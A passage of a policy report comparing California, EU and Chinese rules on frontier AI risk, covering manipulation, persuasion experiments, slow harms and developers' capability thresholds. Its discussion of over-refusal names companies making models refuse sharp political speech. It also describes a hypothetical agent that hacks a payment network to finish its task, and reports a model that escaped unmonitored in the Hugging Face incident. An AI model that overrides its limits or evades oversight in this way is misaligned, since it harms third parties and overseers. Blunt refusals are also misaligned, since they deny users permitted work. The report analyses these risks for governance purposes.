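Constitutional law is a better explanation. The First Amendment protects most political speech, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that a statement doesn't lose that protection just because it is false. California tested this protection in September 2024, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label some of it.

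Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 the same judge struck the law down on First Amendment grounds. He also struck down AB 2655, but on the ground that it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The AB 2655 ruling is therefore not evidence of how the First Amendment limits such laws, although people often cite the two rulings together.

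SB 53 mostly requires companies to assess and disclose risks, so a ruling about disclosure is a closer comparison. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Requiring AI companies to publish assessments of "harmful manipulation" might raise the same objection, because they would have to take a public position on which persuasion is harmful. A narrower requirement to report how persuasive a model is, without judging any message, would be easier to defend.

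However, the rulings can't explain why manipulation was originally left out. Lawmakers introduced SB 1047, the predecessor bill, in February 2024, months before any of these decisions except *Alvarez*. That bill named weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by autonomous models, but not manipulation. The legislative committee's explanation of SB 53's routes relies on marginal risk. The rulings are better evidence that lawmakers had reason not to add manipulation in 2025.

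California also deals with some manipulation in other statutes. Since 2019 it has been illegal there to use a bot to influence a vote or a sale while intending to mislead people about its artificial identity. SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. California and China both have binding rules for companion chatbots that are separate from their frontier AI rules and share some of the same safeguards.

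### Why the EU and China include it

EU law regulated manipulation before the Code existed. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks in Romania, days after the country's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election.

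Existing law shows that European legislators were familiar with the concept of manipulation, but it can't fully explain why manipulation is on the compulsory list. The Code's drafters moved discrimination off that list partly because other laws dealt with it, and they could have moved manipulation for the same reason.

One possible reason for treating manipulation as a systemic risk is that the other laws apply too late or to someone other than the model's developer. The ban covers particular AI systems and practices, and the Digital Services Act covers platforms, so neither requires developers to measure a model's persuasiveness before release. But critics made the same argument about discrimination and lost. Recital 110 of the AI Act doesn't explain the different treatment either, since it mentions both discrimination and disinformation that threatens democratic values. The difference may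 be that persuasiveness more plainly grows with a model's capabilities, which makes it easier to link to the legal definition of systemic risk.

China's reason is easier to document. Its 2015 National Security Law makes political security the "fundamental" element of national security and requires the state to resist harmful culture and keep control of ideology. Chen's article uses the same vocabulary. China Daily (2025) reported a researcher's view that version 2.0 went beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation", which suggests that these topics were already central to the subject and catastrophic risk was added later.

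Political security doesn't explain every entry, though. Information cocoons and emotional dependence harm users whatever their politics. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 names automated cyberattacks, physical danger and self-improving models as the new risks of the past year, but not ideology.

### Whose beliefs, and against whom

The EU and Chinese lists overlap on many practical cases. For example, a foreign service that runs thousands of fake accounts to spread invented stories about a government would be a concern under both. But the lists are based on different ideas of what makes such a campaign wrong.

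| Question | Harmful manipulation (EU) | Ideological security and cognitive warfare (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is protected? | People's ability to form beliefs and make decisions, and through it elections and rights | The political system and its official ideas, along with public order |
| Against whom? | Anyone who could use the model, including a domestic party or a government | Mainly "hostile forces" and others who want to damage the state |
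| Must the message be false? | No, but the method must distort people's judgement | No; falsehood is a separate ground |
| Does its political direction matter? | No | Yes |

If someone used a model to publicise genuine documents proving that a minister took bribes, and said openly who was behind the campaign, this would be hard to call distortion under the Code. In China the same campaign could still count as a threat to ideological security if officials thought it turned people against the Party, because that entry doesn't depend on whether the accusation is true.

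If a government used fake accounts to spread invented statistics in favour of its own policy, the Code's definition would cover a model that enabled this, because it makes no exception for campaigns that support the authorities. In China, the invented statistics could fall under the prohibition on false information, but praise for official policy seems unlikely to count as a threat to official ideology.

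On paper, the Chinese concept is partly outward-looking, because TC260's 2024 wording refers to interference in other countries' affairs. Read literally, that would include campaigns run from China against them. Chen's article covers only interference aimed at China.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that models can out-persuade people. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

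In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much the conversations changed opinions in each group, relative to the comparison group.

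| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None; small bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | Three hours of live practice; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead; £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
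| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the human groups.

The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no relationship with participants' sense that the other side had made things up, so they seemed largely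 unable to tell false claims from accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence.

### What this means for elections

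These results are good evidence of a significant increase in persuasive ability, which is one part of the Code's definition. They are much weaker evidence that a model could change an election. The participants were paid volunteers discussing the kind of policies a survey might ask about, and they weren't choosing between candidates they already had feelings about. In a campaign, the main difficulty may be getting busy voters to spend 14 minutes in a conversation.

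Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The 0.4-point effect was not distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

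A rough calculation shows why the fading matters. Suppose that 20 million people vote, a campaign persuades a million of them to have one such conversation, and, generously, each point on the opinion scale means one voter in a hundred switches sides. If the election came right after these conversations, 129,000 people would switch, changing the margin between two candidates by about 1.3% of all votes. If it came ten months later, only 19,000 would switch, changing the margin by about 0.2%, which could still decide a very close election. This calculation leaves out the other side's campaign, which might use the same model.

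These figures may understate the risk. A campaign could repeat its conversations, and nobody has measured whether repetition sustains the effect. Although the slowed-down AI only matched the coached debaters, a campaign can run a hundred thousand copies of a model, far more than the number of champion debaters it could hire.

The donation result has a different limitation, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is a real action but a cheap one that most people approve of. According to earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and fact-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action.

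### Measuring manipulation before and after release

Persuasiveness is easier to measure than harmful manipulation. The same persuasive ability that raised money for children could spread a lie about a candidate. To test for distortion, an evaluator would also have to check, for example, whether participants ended up with more false beliefs or a poorer understanding of the issue. That is possible for factual questions but much harder for questions of value, like how many immigrants a country should admit.

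Signatories also need a tier higher than the one their model has reached. "More persuasive than expert humans" would have been a natural choice a few years ago, but on this evidence models have already passed it in written conversation. A developer could base a tier on how much of the effect lasts for six months, but it would have to wait that long for the result. There is hardly any acceptable test for effects on high-stakes decision-makers, since nobody can experiment on ministers during a crisis and students playing ministers may behave quite differently. Some companies have set a level anyway, including Google DeepMind (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

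Evidence from actual use could fill part of the gap. At the Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring after release and complement the evaluations done before it, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such a meeting doesn't settle what a company must measure, and this discussion concerned systemic risks in general, but it is especially relevant to manipulation because a laboratory can't reproduce an election campaign.

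A company that monitors its model for voter manipulation may have to examine users' political conversations, which threatens their privacy. It would also see only part of the operation. It might learn from its logs that a customer generated 50,000 messages about a referendum, but not who read them or whether anyone changed their mind. If the customer had downloaded an open model, the developer would not see even the messages.

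### Free expression

Critics of the EU approach can point out that "distortion" is vague and that campaigning consists largely of trying to change people's beliefs. A company worried about the AI Office might make its model refuse to write sharp political speeches. Large parties could hire speechwriters, so these refusals would hurt small groups most. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals.

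The Code asks a company to assess what its model makes possible at scale and to reduce unacceptable risks. It does not prohibit any message or hold users responsible for their opinions. It also lists freedom of expression among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for risks, so they would have reason to consider the damage that excessive refusals could do. These points are a reasonable defence of the text, but a weaker defence of what happens in practice, because a company can choose blunt safeguards and users have no obvious way to challenge them under the Code. Limits on mass-produced accounts and concealed identities would interfere with speech less than refusing to discuss political subjects would.

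The objection to the Chinese approach is more fundamental. If a true statement can threaten ideological security, the rules protect the government from criticism as well as the public from deceit. Chinese officials reply that hostile foreign forces run influence campaigns and that every state may defend its political order. The first claim is plausible, and democratic governments say similar things about foreign interference. It would justify action against concealed foreign operations, but the binding content rules also apply to a Chinese user who asks an honest question. TC260's 5% ceiling on unnecessary refusals shows that regulators don't want models to avoid every sensitive subject, but it does not protect the user's freedom to reach an unapproved answer.

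SB 53 faces a free-speech objection even though it doesn't cover manipulation, because it makes companies publish things they might prefer not to say. Its defenders can distinguish it from the law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* by arguing that a company describing its precautions against nerve agents isn't taking sides in a political argument. The opposite complaint is that California protects speakers but neglects listeners' interest in making up their own minds without thousands of disguised bots trying to influence them. California's bot law partly addresses this complaint by targeting the disguise rather than the opinions bots express. But that law applies to whoever uses the bot, and SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to find out how persuasive their models are.

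## Discrimination, jobs, concentration of power and other slow harms

Some harms from AI build up through millions of small decisions, and others weaken rights or institutions without injuring anyone. Under California's SB 53, none of these harms is catastrophic in itself. The EU's Code directs signatories to consider many of them, and China's Governance Framework lists most of them.

### Where each harm appears

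In the table, "optional" means that a signatory must draw on the example when it looks for risks but doesn't have to conclude that the risk is systemic. None of these harms is marked "required", the label for the four specified systemic risks. The Chinese section numbers refer to version 3.0.

| Harm | Code | Governance Framework | SB 53, section 22757.11(c)(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Optional: Appendix 1.1; bias is also a risk source in 1.3.2 | Listed: 2.1.2(b) | Absent |
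| Loss of privacy | Optional: 1.1 | Listed: 2.1.3(e) | Absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Optional: 1.1 | Nearest: illegal output, 2.1.1(c) | Absent |
| Environmental damage and resource use | Optional: 1.1 | Listed: 2.3 | Absent |
| Harm to non-human welfare | Optional: 1.1 | Nearest: effects on ecology, opening of section 2 | Absent |
| Threats to economic security | Optional: 1.1 | Nearest: 2.1.4(c) | Absent |
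| Concentration of power | Optional: 1.1 | Nearest: foreign technology monopolies, 2.1.4(c) | Absent |
| Job losses | Not by name; nearest is economic security, 1.1 | Listed: 2.3 | Absent |
| Changed attitudes to education and having children | Not by name | Listed: social-order entry, in version 1.0's wording | Absent |
| Disruption of social order | Nearest: society as a whole, 1.1 | Listed: 2.3 | Absent |
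| Gap between those with and without AI | Not by name | Listed: 2.3 | Absent |
| Supply cut-offs | Nearest: economic security, 1.1 | Listed: 2.1.4(c) | Absent |

Of these harms, discrimination comes closest to being one that signatories must assess. In the AI Office's text, the entry on harmful manipulation mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as religion or ethnic origin. A signatory would therefore have to assess whether its model could help someone target a religious minority with lies, but not necessarily whether the model would reject that minority's loan applications.

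China Daily described the derivative class in version 2.0 as covering potential systemic risks to "macro social systems". A risk is "systemic" in this sense if its effects reach a whole society, even if less advanced models can also cause it.

Some of the Chinese entries have no obvious victim. According to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), which translates part of version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI might "subvert the traditional concepts of employment, reproduction and education" and so threaten the stability of society. Someone who decides not to have children isn't necessarily harmed, but the state may still consider the decision harmful because China's population has been shrinking since 2022.

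### How SB 53 leaves them out

Large-scale job losses don't meet any part of California's definition. If employers used frontier models to cut 500,000 jobs that each paid $50,000 a year, over three years, the workers would end up losing $25 billion a year in wages. But expected income is hard to describe as property, and the losses would come from thousands of separate decisions rather than a single incident. None of the listed routes would apply either, because dismissing staff isn't a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and the models would not have evaded anybody's control.

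The other slow harms fall outside the definition for similar reasons. A model that produces abusive images of children does terrible harm, but this isn't on the statute's list of crimes. A small group's use of AI to take over a government could meet the definition if an unsupervised model killed more than 50 people in the process, but the loss of democracy itself wouldn't count.

SB 53 addresses unequal access to AI, though not as a catastrophic risk. It calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and others, but the work depends on the legislature funding it.

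### How the EU test tends to leave them out

A signatory's initial list includes these harms because the Code gives them as examples, and most could satisfy the conditions about market impact and spread across the value chain. The requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is harder to meet.

Environmental damage is a clear example, because it depends mainly on how much computing people use. A billion questions to a mediocre model may take more electricity than a million to the best one. Supply cut-offs have a different cause, since a government imposes them. The risk of job losses probably fails the test if employers mostly cut staff by using cheap, older models, but it might pass if only the newest models could do an accountant's whole job unaided.

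Concentration of power is the harm most likely to pass the test. A company or government with sole control of the most capable model might use it to outcompete every rival, or to replace officials who would have refused unlawful orders. This advantage comes from capabilities that others lack, so a signatory would find it hard to argue that the risk is unrelated to frontier capabilities.

A model's effects on wages or schools may become visible only after it is no longer among the most advanced. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that providers must repeat the assessment for each major decision, such as a new release or a large training run. This gives a signatory more chances to notice slow harms. But if the signatory considers only what each new model adds, the addition may look small every time.

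### A hiring model and two million applicants

Suppose thousands of employers in California, the EU and China use recruitment software built on the same frontier model. Over a year, the software gives unfairly low scores to two million applicants over 50, cutting their chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. They lose 40,000 interviews and, if one interview in five leads to a job, 8,000 jobs. At $40,000 a year each, those jobs would have paid them $320 million a year. The employers still fill the jobs, so other people earn the money.

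This isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Nobody has died or suffered a serious injury, and age discrimination isn't a listed crime. The lost wages would exceed $1 billion after a little over three years, but they wouldn't count toward the law's $1 billion threshold, which covers only damage to or loss of property.

Under the Code, the signatory has to consider the risk but would probably conclude that it isn't systemic, since older software has had the same fault. In 2018, for example, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that marked down women's CVs.

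The best argument for a different answer is that a shared model leads employers to reject the same people. If 20 employers each gave an applicant an independent 10% chance of an interview, the applicant would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one. If all 20 relied on the same score and always reached the same decision, the chance would be only 10%. Real employers' decisions would differ more than that, but the example shows how one model's wide use can shut people out of a whole labour market. However, the problem comes from how widely the model is used, so a less advanced model with as many customers would cause it too.

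The signatory might still have to report the discrimination under the 15-day deadline for breaches of fundamental-rights duties, because Measure 9.3, as worded, doesn't require the signatory to have already identified the risk as systemic. The deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. Learning this could take years, because each applicant sees only their own rejection and somebody has to compare thousands of results to find the pattern.

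The case falls under the Governance Framework's entry on discrimination. TC260 attributes discrimination to developers' choice of features and weights, deliberate or not, and to poor or narrow training data. The entry would apply whether the case affected 20 applicants or two million. The number affected matters only for grading, where the scale of use and the setting would both raise the grade.

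### The argument that slow harms can be catastrophic

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. An existential risk threatens human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. On the decisive view, a single overwhelming event causes it, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative view, AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. These harms reinforce each other and weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

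If she is right, a test applied to one incident at a time will miss most of the danger. For example, a cyberattack on the power grid might kill few people in a country with trusted officials and well-staffed hospitals. The same attack might kill thousands after the country's institutions had decayed for ten years. SB 53's definition could cover the attack but not the decay that made it so deadly.

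*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) connects job losses to the concentration of power. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's interests, and citizens have less power to object. This could happen without any model disobeying an instruction, so tests for loss of control wouldn't detect it.

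Pham makes a comparable argument about the environment in the opinion article *AI and the Red Lines of a Planet under Stress*. He treats AI's cumulative demand for energy, water, land and materials as another dimension of risk, alongside misuse, negligence and rogue systems. The demand is real, but it comes from the whole industry, so it is hard to say what share a rule on frontier models should assign to any one model.

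Nobody knows how much accumulated damage would cause a collapse, and societies adapt and repair themselves. The theory that slow harms could add up to a collapse is hard to disprove, because almost any small harm could be described as a step towards disaster. It gives governments a good reason to monitor slow harms together, but a weak basis for calling each of them catastrophic.

A simpler version of the argument, which doesn't depend on collapse, is that losing a job is just as serious whether 7,999 other people lose theirs in the same week or in different weeks. That seems right about the amount of harm. But sudden disasters can also overwhelm hospitals and leave no time to correct mistakes, while a harm that grows over five years usually gives people some opportunity to stop it. This difference is a reason for special rules on sudden events, though the opportunity is little use if nobody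 measures slow harms.

### Whether other laws fit better

The main reply is that anti-discrimination, labour and data protection laws already deal with most of these harms, and do so better. Anti-discrimination law can protect a single job applicant, whereas a test based on catastrophe would not protect her until the software had rejected enough other people to meet the threshold. These laws also cover the employer, who decides how to use the software, and may entitle the victim to compensation, which SB 53 does not.

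Existing law can cover the hiring example. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, a man claimed that a company's screening software had discriminated against him and other applicants. In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claims together, without deciding whether the software was biased. California has also had regulations on automated employment decisions since October 2025. EU law prohibits age discrimination at work, and the AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. China's employment law names ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief as prohibited grounds for discrimination, but not age, so the Governance Framework's entry may be clearer than the statute.

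New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audits from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The others hadn't necessarily broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether it covers their tools. Companies do have some reason to take hiring bias seriously. AI Governance Weekly, a newsletter for compliance staff, advised them to check hiring tools for bias based on citizenship status, citing a settlement with the US Department of Justice.

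The reply is strongest for discrimination, privacy and abusive images, where there is an identifiable victim and a legal wrong. It is much weaker for job losses. Labour law may require notice or severance pay, but an employer that follows the rules can usually replace its staff, and no single employer is responsible for the total number of jobs lost. The reply is weaker still for concentration of power, because competition law deals with mergers and abuses of market power, and might not stop a developer that gained political influence by keeping its best model for itself.

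Frontier AI rules could help with these last two harms without classifying them as catastrophic. For instance, the rules could require developers to publish figures on which jobs their customers automate, or to tell a regulator who can use their most capable internal models. Developers wouldn't have to predict the unemployment rate, which they can't do reliably before a release.

### What China does about jobs

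China treats job losses as an AI risk in the Governance Framework but mostly handles them through labour and social policy. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for assessments of AI's employment risks and for directing resources towards uses likely to create jobs. On 23 October 2026 it published a text on making AI development "employment-friendly", which proposes creating jobs in new AI fields and developing new occupations. Lianhe Zaobao describes the text as a draft.

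On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said the government would strengthen monitoring and early warning of jobs lost to AI. It would also adapt social security to changes in work and add jobs such as model trainer to the official list of occupations. Xu Tianchen, an economist at the Economist Intelligence Unit, said official guidance on layoffs might follow. Chen Bo, a researcher in Singapore, thought the most practical step was to slow the rate at which AI replaces workers, because new industries take time to appear.

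As the newspaper reports them, none of these measures would require a developer to delay a model because of its likely effect on jobs. Workers have some protection when an employer uses AI to replace them. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker after automating his job. This ruling helps people who already have contracts, but not graduates whom companies never hire.

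China's household registration system ties many public services to a person's registered home, so a migrant worker who loses a job in Shenzhen may not have full access to support there. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai recommends reforming both household registration and social welfare to prepare for the disruption. These reforms would help workers whether they lost their jobs to a frontier model or to much simpler software.

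## How developers turn the definitions into thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to set capability thresholds, and the Code requires signatories to set tiers, but both leave each company to decide how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

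### From a legal harm to a test

A legal definition gives the size or kind of a harm, so a developer first has to work out how its model could cause that harm. Suppose a company sells an agent that carries out long tasks without supervision, and it considers a scenario in which the agent gets stuck, breaks into a payment processor's network to finish its task, and destroys records worth more than $1 billion. This would be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if it was foreseeable and material. A signatory of the Code would assess it under cyber offence or loss of control.

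Next, the developer asks what abilities the agent would need. It would have to find an unknown flaw in well-defended software, move through the network and recover from its own mistakes. A test of whether the model can write malicious code would cover only a small part of these abilities. In a better evaluation, the developer would give the agent the tools that customers' agents have, switch off its safeguards and measure how often its attacks on simulated networks succeed.

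To turn that success rate into a threshold, the company has to estimate how it relates to harm in the real world. Suppose it makes these assumptions:

- Customers give the agent 2 million long tasks a year.
- The agent attacks an outside network in one task in 100,000, or 20 times a year.
- It succeeds half as often against real networks as against simulated ones.
- One successful attack in 100 causes more than $1 billion in damage.

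If the agent succeeded in every simulated attack, the company should expect 20 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1 disasters a year. If it succeeded in 5% of them, the company should expect 0.005, or about a 0.5% chance of a disaster each year. If 0.5% is the most the company will accept, the agent needs stronger safeguards once its success rate passes 5%. Monitoring that stopped nine attacks in ten would raise that limit to 50%. Above 50%, the company would have to improve the safeguards or keep the agent off the market.

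Of these numbers, only the $1 billion comes from SB 53. The company estimates the others, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. If one successful attack in 20 caused $1 billion in damage, the 5% threshold would fall to 1%. Small tests add uncertainty. An agent that failed at 60 simulated attacks in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 5%, which is one reason to set a safety margin.

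Companies rarely publish a calculation like this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that OpenAI's thresholds were mostly qualitative and had no clear link to particular tests. OpenAI now says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, but it doesn't give those results. It makes the final decision by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

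This is partly reasonable, because a precise percentage can hide that the inputs to a calculation may be little better than guesses. But if a company doesn't publish its pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether it changed them when a valuable model came close. SB 53 offers some protection. According to AGORA's text of the law, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That wouldn't reveal a change to a pass mark that was never in the published framework.

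### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI's separate voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's two documents define severity very differently. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of companies' safety documents, says the Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework uses California's much lower figures but, like many summaries of SB 53, refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" and omits serious injuries. OpenAI introduces the figures with "including", so other severe harms can still count.

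Yet the highest cyber tier in the governance framework has almost the same wording as the highest cyber level in the Preparedness Framework, so the figures for deaths and damage seem to have little effect on where OpenAI sets that threshold. This makes some sense, because a model that could break into many well-protected critical systems might cause either amount of damage.

OpenAI's middle tier for chemical and biological weapons covers meaningful help to people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each new model with the previous one, every model might appear to add little, even if together they made an attack far easier. The 2021 baseline also fits SB 53's exclusion for public information fairly well, since the exclusion doesn't apply to information available only from other foundation models.

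OpenAI's description of its framework's scope may be too narrow for California. OpenAI says the framework covers models used internally "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use in general, with circumvention as one example. If an employee used an unreleased model to help make a weapon, the risk would fall under the statute even though the employee had not circumvented the model's oversight.

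### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra shows what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that the unreleased model had done well enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

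- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

After more tests, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, the first of its models to reach that level (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

Samadi explains that a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI acted before the designation was final. By 18 August it had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of its Astra and cyber research also had to wait until it met a stricter security standard. New monitoring, now compulsory for the most capable training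 runs, adds about 20% to their computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

"Critical" is OpenAI's own term and does not determine how the Code or SB 53 applies to a model. Under the Code, the risk from a Critical model could still be acceptable with strong enough safeguards. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have to consider whether an attack could happen in one of the ways the law lists and cause enough damage. But it would have trouble arguing that a billion-dollar attack by such a model was unforeseeable.

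The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also shows that a model can cause a serious incident before it reaches the threshold that triggers the strongest safeguards. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it designated as Critical, was not involved, so the models that carried out the attack must have lacked that designation. Whether a model causes an incident depends on its behaviour and the testing conditions as well as its skill, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped.

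### Anthropic's voluntary policy and compliance framework

Anthropic also separates its voluntary policy from its legal document. The voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, according to Anthropic's transparency page. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 for SB 53 and other regulations, has a longer list: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

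This separation affects what a regulator can enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the statute. If Anthropic broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy, the Attorney General would probably need another ground for seeking a penalty, such as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The same applies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

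Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 uses both. These levels can't replace the legal test, as the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows. In it, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2.

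A signatory could not consider only novel weapons, because the Code's description of CBRN risk includes significantly increasing the impact of an attack, whether or not the weapon is new. SB 53 doesn't require a novel weapon either. Even if the model remained below the company's higher level, the legal risk would depend on how well the safeguards worked and who could get access to the model.

Anthropic had also revised its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 of the policy, which Samadi dates to 26 May, two weeks before it published that card. Any comparison with an earlier model's result therefore depends on which version of the threshold applied to each. According to Samadi, Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities have become harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments can be more subjective than it would like.

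### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers misuse (CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), automated AI research and misalignment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the company chose these areas because "early research" suggested they were the most likely sources of severe harm, but it described no formal method for choosing them. By June 2026 the framework had two kinds of threshold, Tracked and Critical Capability Levels. Samadi reports that a model at a Critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

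Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the abilities that would make them possible, which is close to the method in the invented example. But under Meta's July 2025 framework, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios. This is much harder to meet than SB 53's "materially contribute" test, because a model could contribute a great deal to an attack without making it possible for the first time.

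xAI gave a casualty figure in its August 2025 framework: more than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Californian lawmakers settled on 50 people killed or seriously injured a few weeks later, so xAI could not rely on its figure to comply with SB 53. Mistral, the French developer, signed the Code but was not among METR's twelve companies with published policies. That does not show that it lacks a framework, because signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only when necessary.

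The table covers the frameworks most directly relevant to the three sets of rules. The dates for Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) and refer to the versions in force in November 2025.

| Developer and document | Main harms or capabilities | How it describes severity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars |
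| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | The Code's four specified risks | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Catastrophic risk, through capability thresholds |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Cyber, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control; manipulation by July 2026 | Capability tiers |
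| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Severe harm, through capability levels |
| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (July 2025) | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons | Defined catastrophic outcomes |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Weapons and cyber misuse, loss of control | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion, for misuse |

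OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track a model's ability to speed up AI research, although neither SB 53 nor the Code's list of four risks names it separately. OpenAI's governance framework fits this ability into the legal categories by treating self-improvement as a possible cause of loss of control.

### Whether EU law changed practice on manipulation

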